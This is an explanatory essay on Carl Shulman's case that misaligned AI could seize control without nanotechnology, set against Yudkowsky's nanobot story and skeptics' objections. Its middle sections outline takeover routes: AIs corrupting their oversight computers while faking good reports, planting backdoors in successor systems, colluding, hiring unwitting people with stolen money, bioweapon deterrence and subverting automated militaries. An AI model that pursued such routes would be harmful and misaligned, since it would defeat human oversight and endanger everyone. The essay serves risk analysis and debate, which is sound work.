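# Carl Shulman's argument that AI could take over without nanotechnology

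## Nanotechnology in stories of AI takeover, and why people doubted it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from human governments, by force or trickery. It need not kill everyone. People who worry about a takeover mostly worry about misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, gave one of the most detailed accounts of how a takeover could happen in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a listener compiled as *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. Shulman's account relies on conventional means, which are extensions of what exists today, such as hacking, money, persuasion, threats, biological weapons, robots and armies. The best-known earlier account relied on microscopic machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such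 machines, and many readers who find them implausible also dismiss the danger of a takeover.

Any story of AI takeover needs an explanation of how software could seize control when it has no hands and runs on computers whose owners can cut the power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that the story leading from the training of a new language model to the death of his children still had too many gaps for him to fill. The economics writer Noah Smith saw no plausible mechanism. A less discussed difficulty is that people run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too.

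### Drexler's machines and Yudkowsky's story

Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s, means molecule-sized machines that build things, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. Drexler wanted to put each molecule in place mechanically, with gears, belts and arms shrunk to a few millionths of a millimeter. He and his followers favored "diamondoid" parts, made of stiff carbon cages resembling fragments of diamond, because a flexible arm cannot hold an atom steady.

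The machines' ability to copy themselves matters more than their small size. A common gut bacterium can double in about 20 minutes, and a single cell that had unlimited food and kept doubling at that rate for a day would have 2<sup>72</sup> descendants, almost five billion trillion. A factory that could copy itself would multiply in much the same way, turning one laboratory success into a worldwide industry.

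Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on how to give AI the goals its makers intend, built his takeover story on this proposal. Versions of it go back to 2008. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published in June of that year, tells the best-known one. An AI with internet access works out which DNA sequences would yield proteins that fold into useful shapes, and emails those sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they join up into a crude first factory. That factory builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and make copies of themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They ride the jet stream around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and hide there until a timer runs out, when they kill everyone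 within the same second.

In the story, the AI overcomes every obstacle to a takeover. It hires someone to do its first physical work, its machines need no power stations or supply chains, and its attack leaves no one who could shut it down.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" of what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks Drexler and others have analyzed it closely enough to show what is physically attainable. A real superintelligence might find a more effective method, and people would fare no better against it. He explained the reasoning to Patel in an April 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, using the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Someone playing against AlphaGo can predict that it will win, but not its moves. *AGI ruin* accordingly lists other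 routes to disaster, including an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that treats humans as machinery to manipulate.

Still, he meant the machines as more than an illustration. In the same interview he spoke as someone who expects nanosystems under intelligent control to take matter apart in the fairly near future. And a lower bound holds only if the method it relies on works in time. If it doesn't, he is left with a general confidence that something much smarter than people would find some way to beat them. That may be right, but the skeptics were asking him to spell out how.

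### Could anyone build them, and how soon?

Critics of the story tend to treat three complaints as one: that nobody can build such machines, that building them would take decades, and that talking about them makes a serious warning sound like fiction. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

The claim that nanotechnology is impossible is the hardest objection to defend, since living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves. But cells don't show that Drexler's kind of machine is possible. In *For FAI*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, a materials scientist compared the project to building any Lego structure by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Moving single atoms means breaking and making strong bonds, and the equations that govern them become rapidly harder to solve with each particle added. A biologist in the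 comments pointed out that cells work in water, build everything from a few dozen standard parts and tolerate constant errors, with about one large protein in ten having a wrong component somewhere. Others answered that engineers need not build things the way evolution does, and that studying birds would not have revealed the limits of jet aircraft. Both points seem fair. They suggest that artificial molecular machines could surpass bacteria, but that it is much less certain whether tiny diamond factories that can build anything are possible.

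Research on building with diamond has been discouraging. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build what Drexler had described. One of their early tasks, on paper, was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tool and then withdraw the tool. A tool can't hold single atoms by friction, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break that bond at the right moment. Their calculations showed that the pair attached easily to the surface, but that when the tool withdrew, the lower-energy state was the one in which the atoms came away with it. In simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five and a silicon-tipped one failed every time, though the germanium tool succeeded reliably in a later, more elaborate simulation. Two loaded tools that met face to face would also tend to fuse.

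The laboratory work never got far enough to test this. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticized the scheme in detail, agreed to try it, and work began in 2008. After ten months his team had a few blurry images of the diamond surface. Without a clear image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed where it should, so the team switched to silicon, which is far easier to prepare, and had more success. The collaboration had planned to have working nanofactories on the market by 2030, but it faded out in the early 2010s without having placed any carbon atoms on diamond. When asked about Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023, Moriarty said that science was a very long way from it and that no one had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with the kind of probe that moves single atoms.

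This is evidence about one material and one small, poorly funded effort. It bears more on how soon nanotechnology could be built than on whether physics allows it, and the better objection is about timing. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but it cannot run experiments that fast. Exact quantum calculations are feasible only for small systems. Good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and still need checking against real samples, which someone has to order, prepare and keep clean. An AI working in secret would have to hire people, who work at human speed and may talk, or build an automated laboratory, a large project that itself needs people. Past forecasts also give reason for caution. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. One commenter on *For FAI*, who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology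 around the turn of the century, thought that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about speed went well beyond anything Drexler had said.

Defenders of the scenario reply that the pace of human research is a poor guide to what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, perhaps with an obedient country to do the physical work. Someone in 1600, they argue, would have been badly wrong to judge the prospects for flying machines by the workshops of the day. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says nanotechnology will never arrive, or won't for sixty years. It is a weaker defense of the original story, in which the AI has an email account and one gullible helper. An AI that commands a country and its laboratories already has most of what a takeover is supposed to give it.

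Some defenders go further and say the AI could take over first and develop nanotechnology afterward. The prediction that AI will develop nanotechnology could then still be right, but nanotechnology would not explain how the AI took over.

### The trouble with sounding like fiction

The materials scientist writing in 2013 was less concerned with whether nanotechnology was possible than with how it affected the audience. An AI takeover that uses nanotechnology is less probable than an AI takeover by any means, because it requires two things to be true. Storytellers add such details to make a future vivid, but the details make it less believable to readers who know some physics. *For FAI* describes a scientist nervous about showing the literature on AI risk to colleagues. The author could think of many objections to molecular nanotechnology and very few to AI smarter than humans, and saw no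 reason to tie the second idea to the first.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments by pointing to *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, and said the physics had been done. The author replied that Yudkowsky might be right, but that the subject was still controversial, which was reason enough to leave it out of an argument that didn't need it. Another participant, addressed in the thread as Carl and probably Shulman, asked for a proper technical review. He noted that a 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences had not treated the best-known attack on Drexler, by the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, as decisive. Other readers said they had always taken nanotechnology as one example among a dozen routes to takeover. They argued that an AI would probably find at least one, which is a good reply if somebody describes the other routes.

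By late 2023, Yudkowsky had mostly switched to the example of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" led people to focus on the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. Proteins hold their folded shapes largely through weak forces, and a designer who replaced these with strong bonds might get something like a bacterium but much tougher. Chemists still had objections. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, already occur throughout every living cell, and weak forces are useful wherever parts have to separate again. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* adds that "strong" covers several different properties, and that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein.

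In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, exotic nanotechnology is no longer the main weapon. The AI in the book's central story, Sable, escapes its maker's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. The survivors, short of workers and desperate for treatments, give it more computers and robots. Most of these steps would be familiar even to readers who found diamond bacteria implausible.

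### Takeover by ordinary methods, before Shulman's interviews

*For FAI* outlined the idea that an AI could take over without new physics before Shulman did. Its author was "fully convinced" that an AI smarter than humans could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies, much as human leaders have done, but with better planning. The post covers this in a few sentences and does not explain how the AI would stay switched on in the meantime.

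In June 2022, the same month as Yudkowsky's list, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an essay that supplied much of what was missing. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology. It supposes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and bases its argument on how many copies could run at once. Training such a system might take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and running one copy might take 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Whoever had the computers to train it could therefore run it for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds in total, or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to around 6 percent of the world's working-age population, before they have earned any money to rent more machines. The inputs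 are rough, as Karnofsky says, but training takes so much more computation than running a copy that a tenfold error in either figure would still leave tens of millions of workers.

Karnofsky suggests that the AIs would try to avoid being switched off by finding a headquarters, meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. They might recruit people through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and have them rent the servers in their own names. They might exploit security holes to fake ordinary work on a company's machines while doing something else. If armies already used AI to run their drones, the AIs might defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government. From such a base they could make money, develop biological weapons and manufacture robots. All of this assumes that AIs in different companies and countries would side with one another against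 humans, a premise Karnofsky states openly but does not defend in the essay. If they did not, humans could use most of those 300 million workers to defend themselves.

The essay came out a year before the interviews, but it is not independent of Shulman. Karnofsky thanks him for discussing it and borrows his image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world that has plenty of computers but so far uses few of them to run AI.

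Later in 2023, after the interviews, people making the same case cited historical examples. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs with sieges, steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease, none of which the Aztecs would have had to call magic. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, showed technicians normal readings while it did so, and an AI that had corrupted the systems people use to monitor it could do the same. On this view, killing people would be easier than getting robots to do the manual work of the economy, which would have to come first. An AI that struck before then would be left with mines, power stations and factories and nobody to run them.

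## Shulman's case for takeover by conventional means

Shulman took nanotechnology seriously. In the first interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he said that bacteria and insects already show how fast things can copy themselves, and that the open questions concern the chemistry. He would bet that engineers can improve on biology in some important ways, but he thought it "better not to lean on that" because he could reach many of the same conclusions from premises that more people accept.

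Shulman returned to the subject in the second interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that if an AI could design fast-growing organisms that do physical work on command, a takeover would be much easier than by the methods he had been describing. He stressed methods that need less invention because he saw "a gap in the public discourse" about them. He was therefore arguing from the case that is harder for the AI. Nanotechnology would make a takeover more likely, but readers who doubt it still have to answer the rest of his argument.

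Shulman also holds that anyone who calls an event likely should be able to sketch roughly how it would happen. If AI takes over in a large share of possible futures, a random sample of a few futures should include some coherent takeover scenarios. Patel gave the answer he expected from Yudkowsky, a chess version of the AlphaGo point, that anyone who could describe the program's winning game would play as well as the program. Shulman replied that even a weak player can say something about how strong players win. They build up a better position and later convert it into captures and checks. Likewise, nobody can name the software flaw that a future AI would exploit, but people know a good deal about how hacking, biology and power politics work. They can ask how far an AI would get if it were only as good at these as capable humans are.

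If nobody could sketch a takeover without new physics, that would be a reason to doubt that one would happen. But a coherent sketch doesn't make a takeover probable, since people can write them about many things that never happen.

### Control of the computers that oversee AI

Shulman's account begins with an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in ability he expects once AI does the work of improving AI. He bases this on past research into computer chips. While the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold (about twenty doublings), the workforce behind the improvement grew about 18-fold (about four doublings), so each doubling of the workforce went with four or five doublings of computing power. If AI did the research, every doubling of computing power would also roughly double the number of researchers, far more than the next doubling requires. Progress would speed up until some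 other input ran short. Better software would matter most at first, because it works at once on every chip already in use. He estimates that by the time AI matches people at everything, a research workforce of tens of thousands will have become the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

Many of these AIs might be misaligned without anyone noticing. Training favors behavior that people rate highly. An AI that wants to help people will behave well in training, but so will one that wants only high ratings, or one that has some unrelated goal and knows that misbehaving would get it altered. Shulman borrows a comparison with King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and found out what they were like once he couldn't take it back. The problem gets worse when raters mark a true answer as wrong, as many people would with a famously confusing probability puzzle, because training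 then teaches the AI to tell them what they want to hear.

Karnofsky's essay left open why the AIs would side with one another, and Shulman supplied part of an answer. Putting twice the computing power into one AI research effort makes it go about twice as fast, which is worth more than having two separate efforts, so companies have a reason to pool their machines. The most capable AIs would then share much of their training, and perhaps their motives. If people relied on AIs to police other AIs, and all the AIs wanted a takeover, the AIs could "walk off the job at the same time". This argument is more convincing for AIs inside one company or alliance than for AIs in rival countries, though Shulman supposes that those AIs are compromised too.

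In the next step, which involves no weapons, the AI disables human oversight. The software that adjusts an AI in response to human feedback runs on computers, as do the tools researchers use to inspect its inner workings or catch it lying. An AI could gain control of those computers or, if it had the job of designing its successors, deliberately leave weaknesses in them. It could then switch off every check on its behavior while the checks still appeared to work and people kept receiving good reports. Shulman calls the result a Potemkin village, or false front, and thinks humanity could lose at this early point without knowing it.

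The AIs don't have to escape for this, because they take over the machines they are supposed to be running on. Patel added a human precedent. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture how he could hide a backdoor in it. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, set out a scenario with a similar start. In Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), a swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made it, copies itself outside the company, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government.

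At this stage people still have hard power, the physical ability to stop others from interfering. They could unplug or bomb the server farms, but they see no reason to. Shulman describes two ways the AIs might proceed from there.

### If the AIs wait

Giant server farms are few and easy to find, and they depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. AIs that had already corrupted their oversight would therefore benefit from staying quiet while people built the chip factories, robots and, in time, automated armies that the AIs need.

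Patel asked why anyone would agree to a robot army, and Shulman pointed to international rivalry. He expects AI to increase industrial and military strength so quickly that a great power without it would be helpless against one that had it. A country a year or two ahead could hold off, but when the race is close, each government fears that the other will go first and approves machines it would rather not have. In his scenario, a government eventually gives an order to its largely automated military, the machines ignore it, and no human force is strong enough to stop them.

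When Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of every robot, Shulman replied that dividing control would not help, because the AIs that designed the robots' software would have made all of it vulnerable from the start. He argued that using AI to help rivals verify a treaty would fail for the same reason, and that a country without a robot army would still not be safe if AI ran its factories. Because every government wants to avoid being overthrown, Shulman hopes that governments will restrain the AI race before anyone depends on these machines.

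Armies may change more slowly than Shulman's scenario requires. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler writes that as a company commander in the US military he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He also points out that the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Shulman's robots would be new machines rather than hacked old ones, so the difficulty of disabling existing equipment only partly answers him. Slow change is a more serious objection, because the new forces have to outgrow the old ones before people realize what is happening. That is possible only if robot production grows about as fast as Shulman estimates, doubling within months.

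### If the AIs move early

Some AIs might not have time for this. Companies replace their models, and an AI whose goals differ from its successor's could lose its chance when the successor arrives. Waiting also gives people longer to discover the tampering. Shulman therefore describes what AIs might do before the robots exist, when the AIs would have a great deal of intelligence but hardly any equipment. He expects them to prefer methods that depend more on knowledge than on machinery.

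The simplest method is for the AI to steal money, as the North Korean government already does through hacking, and use it to hire people, including criminals, who don't know who they are working for. Patel objected that banks want to see a person before they open an account. Shulman said that tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't buy a national army but would pay people to do covert physical work.

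A biological weapon would bring an AI closer to the power of a state. Nuclear weapons require uranium mines and centrifuges, whereas biological weapons depend mostly on scientific skill. The Soviet program had about 50,000 people and, in Shulman's view, achieved little with the technology of the day. He expects that AIs far more capable than today's biologists would do much better. The AI would then use its weapon as a deterrent, as nuclear states do. A government that uncovered the plot could still destroy the server farms, but it would hesitate if most of its citizens might die in return.

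Shulman says this would not be enough for a takeover, but it would hold off countermeasures while the AI built robots and infrastructure that could survive without people. Until then the threat is weaker, because the AI would be threatening the workers who keep its power on. The threat becomes more credible once the AI has what Shulman calls a seed, a stock of machinery from which it could rebuild industry by itself.

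An AI could also bargain with countries that had fallen behind in the race and might give a great deal to catch up. Shulman names North Korea, Russia and China as possible customers. The AI could offer technology whose benefits a government could check immediately, in exchange for workers and for server farms under the AI's control. It could add that another government might accept if this one refused. It would threaten the lives of leaders who held out, using what it had learned from hacked communications to make the threats more frightening.

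An AI would need fewer allies if it could give them better help. Shulman cited the opening battles of the two Iraq wars, in which he thought American forces inflicted losses at a ratio of around 100 to 1, largely because their weapons were accurate. AI could improve targeting further. It might also locate the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that nuclear powers keep hidden so that no first strike can destroy them all. When Patel suggested adding propaganda to wreck a country's morale, Shulman was cautious. He said that people resist persuasion and that none of these tools is "a magic weapon", and he wanted listeners to consider their combined effect.

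### The comparison with the conquistadors

Shulman cited an essay by an unnamed OpenAI employee to show that a small force can win by exploiting other people's quarrels. The essay was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which came out in March 2020 on the website of AI Impacts, a research group. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

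Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer an empire of several million people. He allied with local groups who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and subjugated them too. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI would not need "god-like technology" such as swarms of nanobots to take over. He suggested that a war over AI might set humans with AI advisers against humans without them, and that the advisers might be in charge by the end.

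Readers objected that the conquests succeeded mostly because smallpox had killed a large part of the population. Kokotajlo conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He also cited Afonso de Albuquerque, who had no plague to help him. By 1513, Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with a thousand or so Portuguese soldiers. In several battles, his enemies had more cannons than he did.

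Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian and that three conquests prove nothing about AI, but they show that an outsider with a moderate advantage in weapons and cunning can become the center of a coalition and then turn on its members. However, the Aztecs had no earlier European conquests to learn from. Japan did, and it kept its independence in the 1850s despite facing far stronger Western navies. AI also runs on machinery that humans own and can switch off, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over Cortés's soldiers.

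Christiano made the same point about allies in a lecture that Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He said an AI working against human control could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut AI down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

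### Patel's objections

Patel thought that a government would refuse to bargain because it would see that every concession brought the AI closer to victory, and it would rather lose most of its population than all of its power. Shulman doubted that leaders would choose certain death over an uncertain future. They might hope to catch up later. The AI might also promise to treat people well, and it might even keep that promise, since it would give up little by doing so once it had won. Patel hoped that not even Russia or China would be foolish enough to accept such a deal. Shulman replied that each government would worry about the others accepting. He may be right about leaders caught by surprise, but governments that had agreed beforehand to refuse would be harder to divide.

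Patel also brought up the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who outlasted a far better armed United States. Shulman answered that in both wars American forces could destroy any fixed position, but they couldn't stop local people from fighting them within the ethical and legal limits they were under. An AI might ignore those limits, and it would be very good at surveillance. Billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and AI could do the work of monitoring them all. This is a strong reply to the hope that a resistance movement could reverse a takeover, but it doesn't explain how the AI would win control of territory in the first place.

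Shulman conceded more about whether a very large AI could hide. Such a model is easy to store but harder to run, because today's chips can do arithmetic much faster than their fast memory can supply the data. An 80-terabyte model would need a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each just to hold it. Developers can transfer many of a large model's skills to a smaller one, and AIs could eventually design different chips. Still, Shulman agreed that AIs would be most vulnerable in the earliest phase. This gives him a reason to expect secrecy at first, and it makes his argument depend more on corrupted oversight than on escape.

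### How likely is it?

Several methods together can be more dangerous than any one of them. The numbers in this example are invented, not Shulman's. Suppose an AI has three independent routes to power, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 66 percent. But if all three depend on first subverting the computers used for oversight, and the chance of that is 50 percent, the overall chance of success falls to about 33 percent. It falls further if one cause could make several routes fail, as cooperation among the great powers might.

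Steckler, who names Shulman's interview as one of the stories he doubts, thinks the obstacles along each route matter more. He writes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but that a takeover needs so many things to go right that the worst outcomes are improbable. The arithmetic can also support him. A route with five necessary steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, succeeds about a third of the time. At 60 percent a step, it succeeds 8 percent of the time. Three such routes together would give a 22 percent chance of success, or 11 percent if all three depended on the same first step with even odds. Shulman's sketches make the routes easier to imagine but don't establish how likely each step is.

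In 2023 Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He meant a takeover in which AI seizes control of the future, with a big chance of killing everyone. In the 2000s, when he expected people to have more time to prepare, he might have said 10 percent. He called the new figure shockingly high, though it was far below the 95 percent or more that he attributed to Yudkowsky.

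Patel was surprised that Shulman could describe a takeover in such detail and not be more pessimistic. Shulman gave two main reasons. First, the dangerous AIs will develop out of weaker ones, which may never acquire hostile motives, especially if researchers keep putting them in situations designed to expose dishonesty. Second, if hostile motives do appear, people may get another chance while they still control the servers. They could have AIs they don't fully trust help build lie detectors and find better ways to train AI.

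He considers the conspirators' position in that period "astonishingly difficult". If people inspect a thousand random samples of an AI's work and correct what they find, the correction changes every later copy, whereas police who caught one criminal in a million would deter nobody. The AIs would even have to satisfy human judges with plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. These reasons all concern whether AIs would want to take over and could corrupt their oversight unnoticed, so most of Shulman's optimism is about the early stage. He gives much less reason to think that people would win later on.

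Christiano's estimate in 2023 was similar, at 22 percent. By November 2026 he was much more worried. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk over that period at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped that governments would slow development enough to lower it. Later that month he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. The coin flip is not directly comparable with Shulman's one in four, which had no deadline and allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, but Christiano now expects the danger within a few years.

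## Could machines run the economy without people?

An AI that needs human miners, electricians and chip workers cannot do without people, even if it has defeated their armies. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would end that need immediately, because they would live on air and sunlight. Shulman's account includes only ordinary machines, so it requires robots and factories that can build more of both. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth in physical production that would result.

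Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI with enough machines, power and factories to keep growing if every human died. To keep running, it would need robots to maintain its power plants and data centers. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. AIs would need all of this before they could kill everyone and survive, but they could take control with less, because people could keep doing the physical work.

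### Shulman's robot calculation

When Shulman spoke to Patel in 2023, manufacturers were making a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000. That is far too few to run an economy, so he looked for a bigger industry that could switch to making them. Car makers build over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. If a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes and a robot 80 kilograms, 60 million cars weigh as much as 1.1 billion robots. American industry made a similar switch to weapons in the Second World War, though it took several years. Mass is a crude measure, since a good robot costs more per kilogram than a car, but Shulman expects savings on skilled wages to help offset the extra cost.

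Manual labor would be the scarcest input for building the first robots, and Shulman suggests that people could supply it under AI direction. A worker with no training could wear a smartphone on a headset while an AI watched through the camera and explained each movement. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and Shulman guesses that hand movements might be 10 percent of all work. If AI did the thinking and office staff moved to the factory floor, a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labor as now. Human manual labor would stop mattering once robots outnumbered people.

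Shulman then estimates how long the machines would take to double in number. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best factory workers might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year, so it would repay a $50,000 price within months. But that price is for a robot from an existing factory, whose cost the manufacturer normally spreads over about ten years of production. If the whole industrial system is to double in one year, each factory must earn back its cost in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman thinks that mass production, better designs and free mental work by AI could cut costs by about as much. He concludes that the doubling time would start below a year and fall to months.

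The tenfold saving is a judgment, but robots would repay their price quickly even without it. Suppose a robot does $250,000 of work a year and, to be pessimistic, that its whole price is capital cost. With the saving, the price falls from $50,000 to $5,000, then rises tenfold to $50,000, which the robot repays in about ten weeks. If costs only halve, repayment takes a year. With no saving, it takes two years, which is still extremely fast for an economy. The larger weakness is that this calculation uses today's wages, which a billion robots would drive down. Shulman recognized this and said that what matters in the end is how much machinery the machines can make.

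In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he applied the same reasoning to chips and energy. A $30,000 AI chip that did work worth $100 an hour would repay its price in 300 hours. The best solar panels take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Rapid expansion would again lengthen these payback times. TSMC, the leading chip maker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so it could not have paid for its factories out of one year's sales at normal prices. Shulman answers that buyers would pay much higher prices for chips that did such valuable work. He also looked for steps that extra labor can't speed up, such as growing a crystal or letting metal cool. He had not found one that would prevent fast growth, but he invited suggestions.

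### Later estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also begins with people taking directions from AI. They estimate that if ordinary workers and firms came close to today's best, workers would produce about twice as much and better organization would triple output again. Output could double once more if office workers took manual jobs. Together these changes would raise output roughly tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

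After that, growth depends on robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate its speed in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. Factories that made only more factories would therefore take about two years to copy themselves, and perhaps a year or less under expert AI management. The second method resembles Shulman's. A $100,000 humanoid robot doing the work of six laborers who each earn $40,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and free cognitive work by AI shortens it to about one. They trust this method less. Elsewhere in the note they put the first doublings at "a few years", so a year is the optimistic end of their range. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

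Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast industry could grow, including the mines and power stations that supply factories. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder then applied a method from the mathematician John von Neumann that finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest without any running short of supplies. With 2017 production methods and no human labor, output would double about once a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years.

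Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they make, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Even if people invested more, there would be no workers for the extra factories. In a simplified model, if a year's output, after repairs, is worth a fraction *k* of the equipment that produced it, and owners reinvest a share *s*, the stock of equipment doubles in about 0.69/(*sk*) years. With *k* at 0.7, the doubling time is about one year if owners reinvest everything and ten years if they reinvest a tenth. In Binder's full model, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

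Binder's result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. Robots and the chips that run them are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. Giving up fossil fuels would matter more, and would bring the doubling time closer to two years. But Binder assumes that AI can do any job a person could do remotely, and that it could also run robots well enough to replace manual workers. His tables list purchases, so they contain no evidence about whether a robot can do a plumber's job.

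These estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson's earlier work on AI and growth built on Shulman's, and he and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their first method. The estimates all come to about a year, which shows that doing the arithmetic more carefully gives a similar answer, but they all assume that capable robots are available.

### A small starting stock

Even an economy that could double every year would take longer than that to transform the world. When Binder modeled the transition from today's economy, total production took several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Shulman suggested that a robot army might appear within months,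 which is considerably faster, but Binder, unlike Shulman, assumed that technology would not improve.

The starting number of robots makes a large difference. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion, a 100,000-fold increase, takes about 17 doublings.

| Robots at the start | Doublings to reach a billion | Time if each takes a year | Time if each takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.6 | 17 years | 4 years |
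| 100,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 3 years |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 7 years | 20 months |

Car factories matter a lot to Shulman because they could produce the first tens of millions of robots without relying on robots to build one another.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist now, and counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from a Chinese industry report covered in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

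By the research firms' figures, shipments grew four- or fivefold in a year, doubling about every five or six months. That is as fast as anything in Shulman's calculation, but shipments started from almost nothing, and people built these robots in an economy that people run. Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that the bank Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 50,000 that year. Shulman's converted car industry would make 20,000 times as many.

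### Hands, repairs and know-how

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots can do the work. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

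Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force. Robots can dance, but they are poor at this kind of handling. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines much more useful. Binder agrees, noting that people have farmed and welded with artificial limbs that end in two rigid hooks.

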